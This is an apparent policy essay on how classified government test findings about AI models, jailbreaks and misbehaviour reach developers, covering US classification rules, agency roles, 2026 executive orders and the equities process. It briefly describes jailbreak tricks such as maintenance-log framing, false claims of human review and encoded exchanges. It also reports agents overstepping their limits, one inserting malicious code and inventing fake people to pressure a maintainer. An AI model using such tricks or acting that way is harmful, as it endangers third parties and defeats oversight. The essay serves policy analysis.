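# How classified findings about dangerous AI models can reach the developers who must fix them

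## Why a classified finding can fail to reach the people who could act on it

Governments test advanced AI models for abilities that could threaten national security, such as helping someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. Some of this testing is classified, so only people with a security clearance may see the work. A finding is a test result showing that a model has a dangerous capability, that someone can get past its protections, or that it behaves in unintended ways. The developer, the company that trained the model, is usually the only party able to change it. Most of the developer's engineers work in ordinary offices and have no clearance.

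Suppose a tester at a government laboratory spends a week trying to get a commercial chatbot to help her break into a replica of a real dam's control system. The chatbot refuses until she phrases her requests as entries in a maintenance log, and then it writes working attack code. Her report, which is marked Secret, covers the maintenance-log trick in two paragraphs and the dam's weaknesses in thirty pages. The engineer who runs the chatbot's filters at its developer could fix the problem. He needs only the two paragraphs about the trick, which have nothing to do with dams, but he is not allowed to open the report.

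### How information becomes classified

In the United States, most official secrecy rests on the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). It sets three levels of classification according to the harm to national security that officials could reasonably expect from a leak: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. Only someone with "original classification authority" may classify information for the first time. The President, the Vice President and agency heads have this authority, as do officials they have given it to in writing. Whoever classifies the information must be able to identify or describe the damage. The information must also fall into one of eight categories and be something the government owns, controls or had someone produce. If there is significant doubt about whether to classify it, it stays unclassified. Officials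 may not classify information to hide a mistake, restrain competition or prevent embarrassment to an organisation, so protecting a developer's reputation is not a lawful reason to classify a finding.

The tester in the example does what the order calls derivative classification, which means she restates information that is already secret and carries its markings over into her report, without making an original decision herself. Often she works from a classification guide, a document in which an official has listed which elements of a subject are secret, at what level and for how long. Nearly all classification is derivative. Lauren Harper's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) cites 49 million derivative decisions and 58,501 original ones in 2017, the last year with a government-wide count, a ratio of more than 800 to one.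 What happens to an AI finding therefore depends heavily on existing guides, which were probably written for other purposes. A guide to dam control systems, for example, will cover the dam's weak points at length but probably not ways to persuade a chatbot to do what it is meant to refuse.

If no classification guide covers a result, a tester who believes it needs classifying must protect it and send it to the agency with authority over the subject, which has 30 days to decide. But to make sharing easier, people who classify derivatively must, whenever practicable, move the classified part into an addendum or prepare a version at the lowest possible level (intelligence agencies call the shareable part of a report a tearline). Busy testers may often find it impracticable to prepare these versions.

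A clearance would not by itself let the engineer read the report. He would need a favourable decision on his eligibility, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a "need to know", and his employer would need a facility clearance, which is the government's decision that a company may have access to classified information. The engineer has a need to know only if someone in the executive branch determines that he requires that specific information to "perform or assist in a lawful and authorized governmental function". Repairing a commercial chatbot is not obviously a governmental function. An agency could reasonably hold that the engineer is assisting with one, but he cannot decide that for himself.

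### Nuclear secrets, and the category below secret

Nuclear weapons information falls under a separate law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which the executive order cannot override. The Act's main category is Restricted Data. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) defines this as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy, except what the government has declassified or moved out of the category.

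Under the executive order, information is open until an official classifies it, but new information that meets the definition of Restricted Data is treated as classified until the Energy Department's director of classification rules on it. If a chatbot gives a government tester a novel and plausible detail of a bomb design, she has to treat the answer as classified as soon as it appears. Her agency cannot release it, because the Energy Department is responsible for declassifying Restricted Data. Restricted Data also has no set date for declassification, though other classified information normally does.

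Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI*, officials presume that basic physics, civilian power reactors and general descriptions of how plants make nuclear material are unclassified, which presumably covers much of what ordinary users ask a chatbot about. But unlike the executive order, the same rules let the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy declare in writing that information a private party generated without any government contract is Restricted Data. The department must then announce in the Federal Register that it has made such a decision, though not what it covers. A developer that tests its own model for knowledge of nuclear weapons could in principle have its results classified.

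Some unclassified information is also restricted, as controlled unclassified information, or CUI. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016) applies the term to unclassified information that the government, or someone acting for it, creates or holds, and that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to control. Reading it takes no security clearance. The rule does not bind private companies directly, but agencies are to write the handling conditions into agreements with them whenever feasible. The scheme is still in use. In a notice of 2 September, the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises government secrecy, reminded agencies that each must have a CUI programme and pointed them to the rules on agreements with outsiders (ISOO, 2026).

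Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI) seems well suited to the maintenance-log trick. An official could remove the details about the dam, mark the remaining two paragraphs as CUI and send them to the developer in San Francisco. But even if the jailbreak is sensitive, the official can use the label only if an existing CUI category covers it. An agency's general discretion to keep information quiet is not a legal basis for the label, and marking material that does not qualify is misuse.

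### Why the test of a public model is secret at all

Testing a model that anyone can buy can generate secrets because of what the government brings to the test. The model itself belongs to the developer, and the executive order does not cover it.

Both the test and its result can be classified. In a weapons exam, each question reveals which step the government considers hard, and the reference answers used to grade the model may be the secret itself. A hacking test may target a copy of a real system, and the classification order has a category for the vulnerabilities of "systems, installations, infrastructures". An intelligence agency may measure the model against its own methods, which fall into a separate category. An adversary who learns that a particular model on public sale can help a novice overcome a particular obstacle knows what to buy and what to use it for. Even a collection of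 public facts can become classified if combining them reveals a connection that none of them reveals alone, and chatbots are very good at combining public facts.

Agencies have moved quickly from trying out classified tests of AI models to making them policy. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reported that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the US nuclear stockpile, had been testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet since April 2024. Anthropic believed this was the first time a frontier model had been used in a top secret environment. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements support testing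 in classified environments, and developers frequently hand over models with their safeguards reduced or removed. A month later Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, called for a classified process to benchmark AI models' hacking skills.

### Four kinds of finding

How much a developer loses by not hearing of a finding depends on what it could have done about it.

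A dangerous capability, such as guiding an amateur through a step of weapons work, doesn't come from a particular line of code that the developer can patch. The developer can put a filter in front of the model, restrict who may use it, try to train the knowledge out, or withhold the model. After a year of NNSA testing, Anthropic chose a filter. NNSA wrote a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy, at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could receive. The staff used the list to build a classifier, a smaller AI system that labels conversations as harmful or benign. On artificial test prompts, it caught 94.8% of the weapons queries and raised no false alarms. In real traffic, it flagged some people who were only discussing events during a period of news from the Middle East. The filter also leaves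 the dangerous knowledge in the underlying model.

A safeguard bypass, or jailbreak, is a way of getting past a model's protections against harmful requests. It is the kind of finding most like an ordinary software bug, but the repairs vary greatly in size. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a small repair and a large one. Government testers found they could get past a classifier by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the material, and Anthropic fixed the flaw. The testers also built a universal jailbreak, one that works for many different harmful requests, by encoding the exchange so that the filters did not recognise it. Anthropic decided that blocking this one encoding would leave the underlying weakness in place, so it restructured its safeguards.

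Unintended behaviour, where a model does something nobody asked for, is harder to fix. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, found a serious case in July 2026 while measuring hacking skills. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of one challenge across seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the live internet. In the worst sequence, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several fake people to press the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. A filter might stop the next such attempt, but it would not remove whatever made the model try. Anthropic wrote in September that it was fixing or removing training environments that reward misaligned behaviour and expanding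 its alignment training, and called the field "unsettled science".

Lastly, a model under test may discover flaws in other people's software. Fixing them is up to the software's maintainers, and the model's developer learns only that its model is good at finding them. The executive order of June 2026 provides for a clearinghouse to check these flaws and coordinate the patches. But if the agency that ran the test would rather keep a flaw for its own operations, it may not tell the maintainers.

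### Hosted models and released weights

The time a classification decision takes matters most when the fix is quick. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes one such fix. CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. The testers first thought the flaws were useless to attackers, but they then combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. It could have let a skilled attacker take over the computer systems the agent was using and pose as the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI reported the flaws immediately, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

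OpenAI could make the repair in one day because the model and its filters run on machines the company controls, where a change applies to every user. A 30-day wait for a decision on whether the report is secret looks very long by comparison.

Once a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone who has downloaded them can run the model on their own hardware indefinitely, without the developer's filters. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot recall the old one. Theft of the weights has much the same effect. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) works through a scenario in which users bypass the safeguards of a publicly released model to develop biological weapons, and warns that leaked or stolen weights could significantly weaken the government's ability to respond. A finding about released weights is still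 worth passing on because the developer can avoid repeating the mistake in its next model, but it will do little about the copies already in circulation.

### What the developer's two teams need

Inside the company, a finding may need to reach one of two teams. The safeguards team builds the filters, monitoring and refusals that guard against misuse. The alignment team works on the model itself, trying to make its aims and behaviour match what the company intended.

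A safeguards team can do a lot with limited information. It wants the prompts that worked, the model's answers and some indication of which filter let them through, and much of this remains after the secret subject is removed. If phrasing a request as a maintenance log gets questions about dams past the filter, it may well do the same for an unclassified subject, and the tester can send that example instead. Judging by the nuclear classifier, a team can sometimes manage without the original prompts if it has a good description of what to look for.

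Alignment work depends far more on context. UK AISI found that in a number of its runs a faulty task description had led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going beyond the intended scope, but in other runs the agent misbehaved even with correct instructions. Nobody had told it to avoid deceiving people, and the testers had deliberately given it internet access. In three earlier incidents, by contrast, Claude models got online through a misconfiguration in an outside company's test environment, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Researchers need the full transcript and the exact set-up to judge whether such behaviour reflects the model's aims, a badly written task or a mistaken belief that it was in a simulation. Anthropic discovered those three incidents by rereading transcripts, according to its *Investigating three real-world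 incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

If the British test had used a classified target, its transcripts would probably have been classified too, because secret details would have appeared in many steps of the agent's work. Removing those details would also remove much of the evidence. A tester could repeat the test on an unclassified target and send those transcripts instead, but the behaviour might not recur. Nine of the 43 British runs with Mythos 5 went wrong, as did one run with another model, and a single agent took most of the unsanctioned actions in one sustained campaign.

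## Who tests the models and what they must tell the developer

Which agency ran the test partly determines whether a developer receives a transcript, a score or nothing. Besides CAISI and NNSA, the American agency that matters most here is the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers signals intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks. It leads testing for hacking capabilities. All three agencies rely largely on companies to hand over unreleased models voluntarily.

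### CAISI, its five developers and the NSA

In August 2024, CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get major new models before and after their public release. It also planned to work with its British counterpart to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements. Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 brought the number of developers to five. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

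Both announcements are vague about what the developer gets back. The first mentions only a plan to provide feedback, and in the second NIST writes of "driving voluntary product improvements". Neither mentions a deadline or an obligation to report a finding. CAISI may have promised more in the agreements themselves, but outsiders would struggle to find out. The 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In practice, CAISI has sometimes reported findings very quickly, as when it immediately told OpenAI about the flaws in ChatGPT Agent.

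CAISI also convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group of experts on AI and national security. Evaluators from across government may join CAISI's tests and give feedback through the taskforce. This gives CAISI expertise it lacks in house, but a test result may then contain another agency's secrets, which CAISI cannot declassify by itself.

The NSA is a customer for these models as well as a tester. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in August that the agency wanted access to "all the models", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*. The article also cites a New York Times report that the agency was trying out Anthropic's Mythos to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well it finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. An agency that uses models this way may value a dangerous capability,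 and has less reason than CAISI to want the developer to train it away.

Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) cites a Washington Post report from May that spy agencies and the Commerce Department were at odds over who should evaluate models. In Defense One's *'It would be insane' for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026), Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, argues that intelligence agencies need to see models with hacking skills early, but that Commerce should have a role too.

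### The channel that existed until June 2026

For about nineteen months, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), usually called NSM-25, specified who should report a finding to the developer. Under it, the AI Safety Institute led unclassified testing, and other agencies ran classified tests in their own fields. The NSA tested for hacking risks, the Energy Department and NNSA tested for nuclear and radiological risks, and several departments were to plan tests for chemical and biological weapons risks.

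Any agency that tested AI systems had to send its results to the institute within 30 days of finishing. If the institute or another agency determined that a model's capabilities "could be used to harm public safety significantly", the institute was the government's main point of contact for telling the developer. It would also pass on any advice about reducing the risk.

Under those rules, the tester who used the maintenance-log trick would have known where to send her report. A cleared official at the institute could have read it and worked out how much of it the chatbot's developer was allowed to know.

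The duty had limits, though. Agencies had to share results with the institute only as far as the protections for classified information allowed, so the memorandum did not widen access to secret reports. It also specified who would inform developers but set no deadline. The only firm instruction to tell developers about risks before deployment applied to the institute's own preliminary tests of at least two models. The duty also applied only to dangerous capabilities. A jailbreak that unlocked one would probably qualify, but a model that deceived its testers in a harmless task probably would not.

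NSM-25 required the institute to report to the President at least once a year on what the tests had found, whether the developer needed to act, and whether the remedies had worked. The Energy Department had to file a similar assessment of nuclear risk and recommend whether corrective action was necessary. To keep a serious finding to itself, an agency would have had to omit it from a report to the President.

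### What replaced it

On 5 June 2026, President Trump rescinded NSM-25 and its associated guidance and replaced them with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) justifies the change on the grounds that NSM-25 was outdated and had burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates". That complaint does not obviously apply to a rule about which office contacts the developer.

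The new memorandum is mostly about getting AI to soldiers and intelligence officers quickly. Two of its provisions resemble the old channel. One gave the defence, energy and intelligence chiefs 120 days, until early October, to develop partnerships with willing companies. These may include sharing intelligence about threats, help with vetting staff, and joint red-team exercises, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. A developer that took part in such an exercise would presumably learn the results. But the partnerships are meant to protect the companies' technology from theft and copying, and the listed activities do not include sharing findings about a model's own behaviour.

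The other provision has the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence submit standard methods for testing AI, for publication "where appropriate". Published methods would help a developer run similar tests, but the developer would still have to find on its own any flaw the government had already found.

NSPM-11 defines "AI incident response" to include fixing the fault, but then never uses the term. The drafters may have cut a section, or the term may appear in the classified annex that was due within 90 days. The annex might also contain a procedure for telling developers, but their uncleared staff could not read that either.

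CAISI is still industry's main contact in government for testing, joint research and best practice, because its designation by the Secretary of Commerce did not depend on NSM-25. But nothing in the public text now seems to require the NSA or NNSA to give CAISI their results, and CAISI cannot pass on results it has not received.

Agencies and developers can cooperate without a presidential instruction. NNSA began testing Claude six months before NSM-25 existed, and its work with Anthropic led to a working filter. A formal duty to tell the developer is most useful when an agency would rather keep quiet or when relations between the two have soured. That is a realistic concern, since the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk this year and Anthropic sued.

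### "As appropriate"

The White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which the President signed three days before NSPM-11, contains the rule that now comes closest to covering the developer's side. Section 3 assigned two tasks, due within 60 days, to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps civilian agencies and companies defend their networks.

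They had to develop a classified process for measuring the hacking ability of AI models and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model is covered, after consulting other officials. They also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under this framework, a company can ask whether a model it is building is covered, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The company and the government choose those partners together. The order rules out any mandatory licence or permit.

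Developers' claim to be told the result rests on a single clause, which directs the agencies to develop the benchmark and set the threshold, "sharing such assessments with AI developers and researchers as appropriate". Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) takes this to mean that developers may or may not be told. In the same article, Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, points out the oddity that developers can decline the program but not the label.

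It is unclear who decides what is appropriate. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, seems to think the NSA's director does, judging by a letter his office released in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). The order's wording suggests that the whole group of agencies decides, because it gives the director power over "such a determination", which most naturally means the threshold or the label. This may make little difference in practice, because the NSA is likely to hold the results.

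The order also does not define "assessment." The word could refer to the full record of what the model did, a score, or merely the fact that the model is covered. The engineer who runs the chatbot's filters can do a great deal with the full record, not much with a score, and nothing with the fact of coverage alone. Because the benchmark measures only hacking, the clause does not cover findings about biological weapons or about a model that schemes against its testers.

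The order sets no deadline for sharing results with the developer. The access period lasts at most 30 days, and an agency has 30 days to decide whether an unfamiliar result is secret, so the whole access period could pass before anyone knew whether the developer was allowed to hear the result. A developer could not challenge this in court, because the order creates no enforceable rights.

The agencies need some discretion, because the clause covers outside researchers as well as developers, and the NSA shouldn't have to give every AI researcher a classified assessment. A full explanation would sometimes also reveal how the agency breaks into computers. But the drafters could have separated the two groups and told the agencies to inform the developer unless there was a specific reason not to. As written, an official can comply with the order without telling the developer anything, whether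 they carefully decided against it or never got round to it.

*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, stresses that an intelligence agency, not a civilian body such as NIST, makes the final decision on which models are covered. The lead agencies must consult NIST's parent department, among others. An intelligence agency is well placed to judge how dangerous a hacking tool is, but it does not usually tell outsiders what it has learned.

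### Why the clearinghouse does not fill the gap

The order's AI cybersecurity clearinghouse handles flaws in software, not findings about models. The Treasury leads it, with the NSA and CISA, in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and the operators of critical infrastructure. It organises the search for software flaws, checks them, decides which to fix first and coordinates the patches.

All of this suits a flaw that an AI model finds in a widely used web server, for example. Thousands of organisations run the server, several AI companies may find the same flaw in the same week, and somebody has to make sure that the patch reaches everyone who needs it. But there is no patch to distribute for a jailbreak in a hosted chatbot, and there may be no fix at all for an unwanted tendency in the model.

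The line is somewhat blurred. The Congressional Research Service describes the clearinghouse more loosely, as a place for "AI-related vulnerabilities and threats", and the ChatGPT Agent attack combined conventional security flaws with a trick for hijacking the model. The clearinghouse could plausibly have handled the conventional flaws. To handle the hijacking trick, its staff would need a wider mandate than the order gives them, and perhaps more money. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury made no specific request to fund the clearinghouse for 2027.

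CISA's part in it may also be harder than it looks. In April, CISA had no access to Mythos, while CAISI was reportedly testing the model and the NSA was using it, according to Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

### The framework of August 2026

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its deadline at the start of August but declined to publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) explains that the framework itself is not classified, although the benchmark and the threshold are. An official told Axios that this doesn't mean the White House will "broadcast" the details to everyone. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies will see them, which leaves other companies, researchers and allied governments to guess what the framework contains.

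Some of the framework's contents leaked. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that it covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, though a person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Officials from across the administration will run the reviews. During a review, the model is kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and the company's own employees may have limited access.

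Under the reported terms, companies should submit models as close to launch as possible rather than early versions. This makes sense for measuring what the public will get, but it leaves less time for repairs. If the government finds a flaw a few weeks before launch, the safeguards team may still be able to adjust a filter, but the alignment team is unlikely to have time to retrain the model. The company would then have to delay the launch or release the model with the flaw.

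The other term excludes open-weight models, as Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) confirms. A warning before release matters most for these models, because nobody can recall released weights. There are reasons to leave them out, since the administration wants American open models to spread around the world and Chinese developers would be unlikely to submit theirs anyway. But excluding them means the scheme covers only the models that are easiest to fix after release.

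It is not public whether the framework includes a promise to tell developers what the reviewers find. The order requires the framework to cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure, which are all conditions on the government's access to the model and don't address what the company gets in return.

Critics have mostly objected to the secrecy itself. Nolan reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, called the framework a rulebook that cannot work if only the companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that is usually wary of regulation, called it a "de facto licensing regime". *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026) describes a letter in which Senator Mark Warner of Virginia and four Democratic colleagues complained of opaque standards.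 A Semafor columnist suspected instead that there is nothing to hide yet.

The columnist may have been right at the time. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the White House announced no agreements after its August meeting with the companies, and Kosiba's remarks at the end of the month did not establish that anyone had submitted a model. The NSA's dealings with developers have since intensified. In December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, which they had reported to the government first. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) compares what followed to "a secret regulatory regime". The developers passed their findings to the government quickly, but the public rules do not require the government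 to do the same for developers.

### The order to stop publishing

One week after the President signed the executive order, administration officials reportedly told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies put the order into effect. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Amrith Ramkumar first reported this in The Wall Street Journal on 9 June 2026, relying on unnamed sources. Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cites Ramkumar's article, *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, and Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises it. A White House spokeswoman replied only that many agencies were contributing to the President's AI agenda.

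The reported reason was concern that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The concern has some merit, because a public report that one model is much better than its rivals at a certain kind of attack would help an attacker choose which one to use. It would also be strange for the NSA to classify a model's hacking score while CAISI published a similar one. A pause while officials decide what is secret could prevent an irreversible disclosure.

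Budd argued for publishing CAISI's findings. CAISI had published research on serious security weaknesses in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and American businesses could use it to avoid them. Open findings also help other researchers build better tests. Budd did not object to the NSA's new role, and asked only that CAISI's research appear "to the extent possible". According to the Journal, some officials complained instead that the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

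Under its reported terms, the pause did not stop CAISI from privately telling a developer about a flaw in that developer's model. CAISI was expected to keep evaluating models and working with other agencies. The pause hurts developers that have no agreement with CAISI, because a public report may be the only one they get. It also hurts companies whose models share a weakness that CAISI found in another company's model. Outsiders lose a way to check whether a developer acted on a flaw it was told about.

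A blanket halt on publishing seems hard to justify for long. CAISI could have withheld the scores and methods that worried officials and kept publishing the rest, as agencies are supposed to do when a document is only partly sensitive.

### Senator Warner's account of Mythos

Two days after the Journal's report, Warner, vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, disclosed a classified result at a Banking Committee hearing on AI. The hearing was held in open session, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026). Arguing that the government should require tests before release, Warner said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and US Cyber Command.

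The Economist quoted the remark, and within days people on social media were falsely claiming that Mythos had hacked the NSA. According to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened*, the NSA itself had used the model in an authorised exercise to look for holes in its own networks. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, said of the remark that it would be "a mistake to read that literally". He thought the result surely depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions, and regretted leaving out that caveat.

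A US official then gave the Associated Press a more modest account, which appears in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. The official said that Mythos had identified some vulnerabilities within hours in tests that Anthropic and intelligence agencies ran together, but that this did not mean it had been able to exploit them in that time. A developer deciding how tightly to restrict a model would want to know whether it had exploited the vulnerabilities or only found them. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

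The public has a senator's memory of what a general told him, a journalist's guess about the conditions, and an anonymous official's correction. The official's version is the most believable because it is the most specific and the least dramatic, but nobody outside can check it. All three accounts leave out the details an engineer would need: which tools the model had, how much the human experts helped, and whether its safeguards were on. Anthropic may have known these details because it took part. Any other company with a model of similar ability had only the public accounts.

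### The British arrangement

UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, a civilian ministry, but it works closely with the intelligence services. Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reports that the NSA's British counterparts say they have access to Mythos through the institute. In the United States, an intelligence agency decides which models are covered and may or may not tell the developer. The British intelligence services go through the institute, which also talks to the developer's engineers about ordinary testing roughly every week. If a classified result needs rewriting for a company, the intelligence services already work with people who know what the company could use.

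The institute reports to developers mainly through these working relationships. Its testers, like CAISI's, dealt directly with Anthropic and OpenAI over the weaknesses they found in 2025. It also publishes a good deal. In its account of the unsanctioned actions that models took during its hacking tests in July, it attributed 17 of the 19 to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It also admitted that its own staff had switched off important safeguards. CAISI's instruction to stop publishing was then less than two months old.

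The July tests could be published because their subject was not secret. A British test built on intelligence material would face the same obstacles as an American one. The developer would probably also be American, so British testers would have to share the finding abroad as well as outside classified channels.

The institute also depends on access that the US government can cut off. When the administration barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models in June, UK AISI lost the use of Mythos, Straight Arrow reports. UK AISI is one of the few bodies that have the clearance to study such a model and usually tell its developer what they find, but for part of June it could not study Mythos. It was testing Mythos 5 in July.

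## Deciding whether to tell the developer: the equities process for software flaws

The public rules on AI testing let officials share a result "as appropriate" but give them no procedure for deciding when sharing is appropriate. The government has such a procedure for ordinary software flaws. When the NSA finds a flaw in Windows, it can tell Microsoft, which will fix it for everyone, or keep the flaw secret and use it to spy on people who run Windows. The government decides which to do through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), in which an "equity" is an agency's stake in the outcome.

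According to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, the government created the equities process in 2010 but kept it secret until 2014. Officials revealed it while denying a press report that the NSA had spent two years exploiting Heartbleed, a serious flaw in software that encrypts web traffic. Michael Daniel, who advised President Obama on cybersecurity, says that between 2010 and 2013 the NSA internally reviewed the software flaws it knew of, with little involvement from other agencies. A lawsuit led to the release of the original charter in 2016, and the government published a revised one in November 2017.

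### From the finder to the vendor

Under the *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), an agency should tell the vendor about a flaw unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it for lawful intelligence, law enforcement or national security. A flaw enters the process if it is newly discovered and not publicly known. A flaw the vendor already knows about counts as publicly known, even if nobody else has heard of it.

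An Equities Review Board decides whether to tell the developer about a flaw. Its members come from ten bodies: the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the White House budget office, and the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice, State and the Treasury. Other agencies may join when they have a stake in a particular flaw. An official on the National Security Council staff directs the process. The NSA, as secretariat, receives and circulates the submissions, keeps the records and writes an annual report. It also has people on the board, through the Defense Department, and presumably submits a large share of the flaws.

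| Step | Who acts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | The agency that found the flaw describes it, lists the affected products and recommends disclosing or keeping it | As soon as practicable |
| Notification | The NSA secretariat alerts the other agencies | One business day |
| Claiming a stake | Agencies with a stake agree or object | Five business days |
| Discussion | Experts from the agencies that disagree look for a consensus | Seven business days |
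| Decision | The board decides by consensus or, failing that, by vote | The next monthly meeting, or sooner if urgent |
| Disclosure | The agency that found the flaw tells the vendor | Seven business days, where possible |

An agency that loses the vote can appeal to the National Security Council. If the board decides to keep a flaw secret, it must review the decision every year, or sooner if it learns that criminals or a foreign government are exploiting the flaw.

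The board also has options between telling the vendor everything and telling it nothing. It can share advice on protection without describing the flaw, inform only selected parties, or limit how agencies use the flaw. It can also tell the vendor about the flaw by "indirect means", which the charter does not explain.

If the board chooses disclosure, the agency that found the flaw normally contacts the vendor, on the theory that it understands the flaw best. It sends the secretariat a copy of what it disclosed and then follows up. If the vendor refuses to fix the flaw or takes too long, the agency reports back and the government can take other steps to protect people. The public rules on AI findings do not require anyone to check whether the developer fixed the problem.

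### What the board weighs

The charter divides the board's considerations into four groups, and the group on defence is by far the longest. It covers how widely people use the product, what access an attacker would need, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how much harm they could do with it. It also covers whether the vendor is likely to produce a patch, how many users will install it, and whether attackers will reverse-engineer it to find the flaw and then attack users who have not updated.

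The board weighs this against the flaw's value for intelligence, military operations and police work. It considers what the flaw has already yielded, what it might yield in future, and whether it works against high-priority targets. It also considers whether agencies could get the same results another way and whether disclosure would expose their sources or methods. The two remaining groups contain one question each, the first about harm to the government's relations with industry if its knowledge of the flaw came out, and the second about harm to its relations with other countries.

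The charter doesn't weight these questions, so two boards could answer all of them honestly and reach opposite decisions. Katie Moussouris, a specialist in vulnerability disclosure who used to work on security strategy at Microsoft, told Zero Day there is no reliable formula for estimating the risk. She doubts the government can do better than Microsoft, which she said struggles because other companies embed its code in medical devices, banking machines and many other products that it cannot count.

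### Flaws that never reach the board

An agency does not have to submit a software flaw for the board's review if it bought the flaw under a nondisclosure agreement, which a seller with several customers for the same flaw will want. Flaws that a foreign government shares under a memorandum of understanding are also exempt. The charter has a further exception for sensitive operations, detailed in a classified annex. Agencies must still report each exempt flaw to the board's chair, and the other members learn how many exempt flaws each agency has.

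There is a practical case for the exemption, because a seller who expected the government to tell Microsoft about a flaw would sell it to someone else. But the exemption also lets an agency avoid the board by signing a contract. The presumption in favour of disclosure does not apply to the flaws that agencies pay for, which are probably among the ones they most want to use.

Oversight from outside the executive branch is limited. Early attempts in Congress to write the review into law failed, and Congress required reports instead. The process therefore remains a policy that a president can change, although the administration must notify the intelligence committees. Those committees receive a classified report each year on how many flaws agencies submitted, excluded from review and disclosed. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat from Oregon, told Zero Day that the public still does not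 know how often the agencies that hack outvote the agencies that defend. Wyden's office said that the committees do not learn enough from the classified reports either.

### Thirty-nine disclosures

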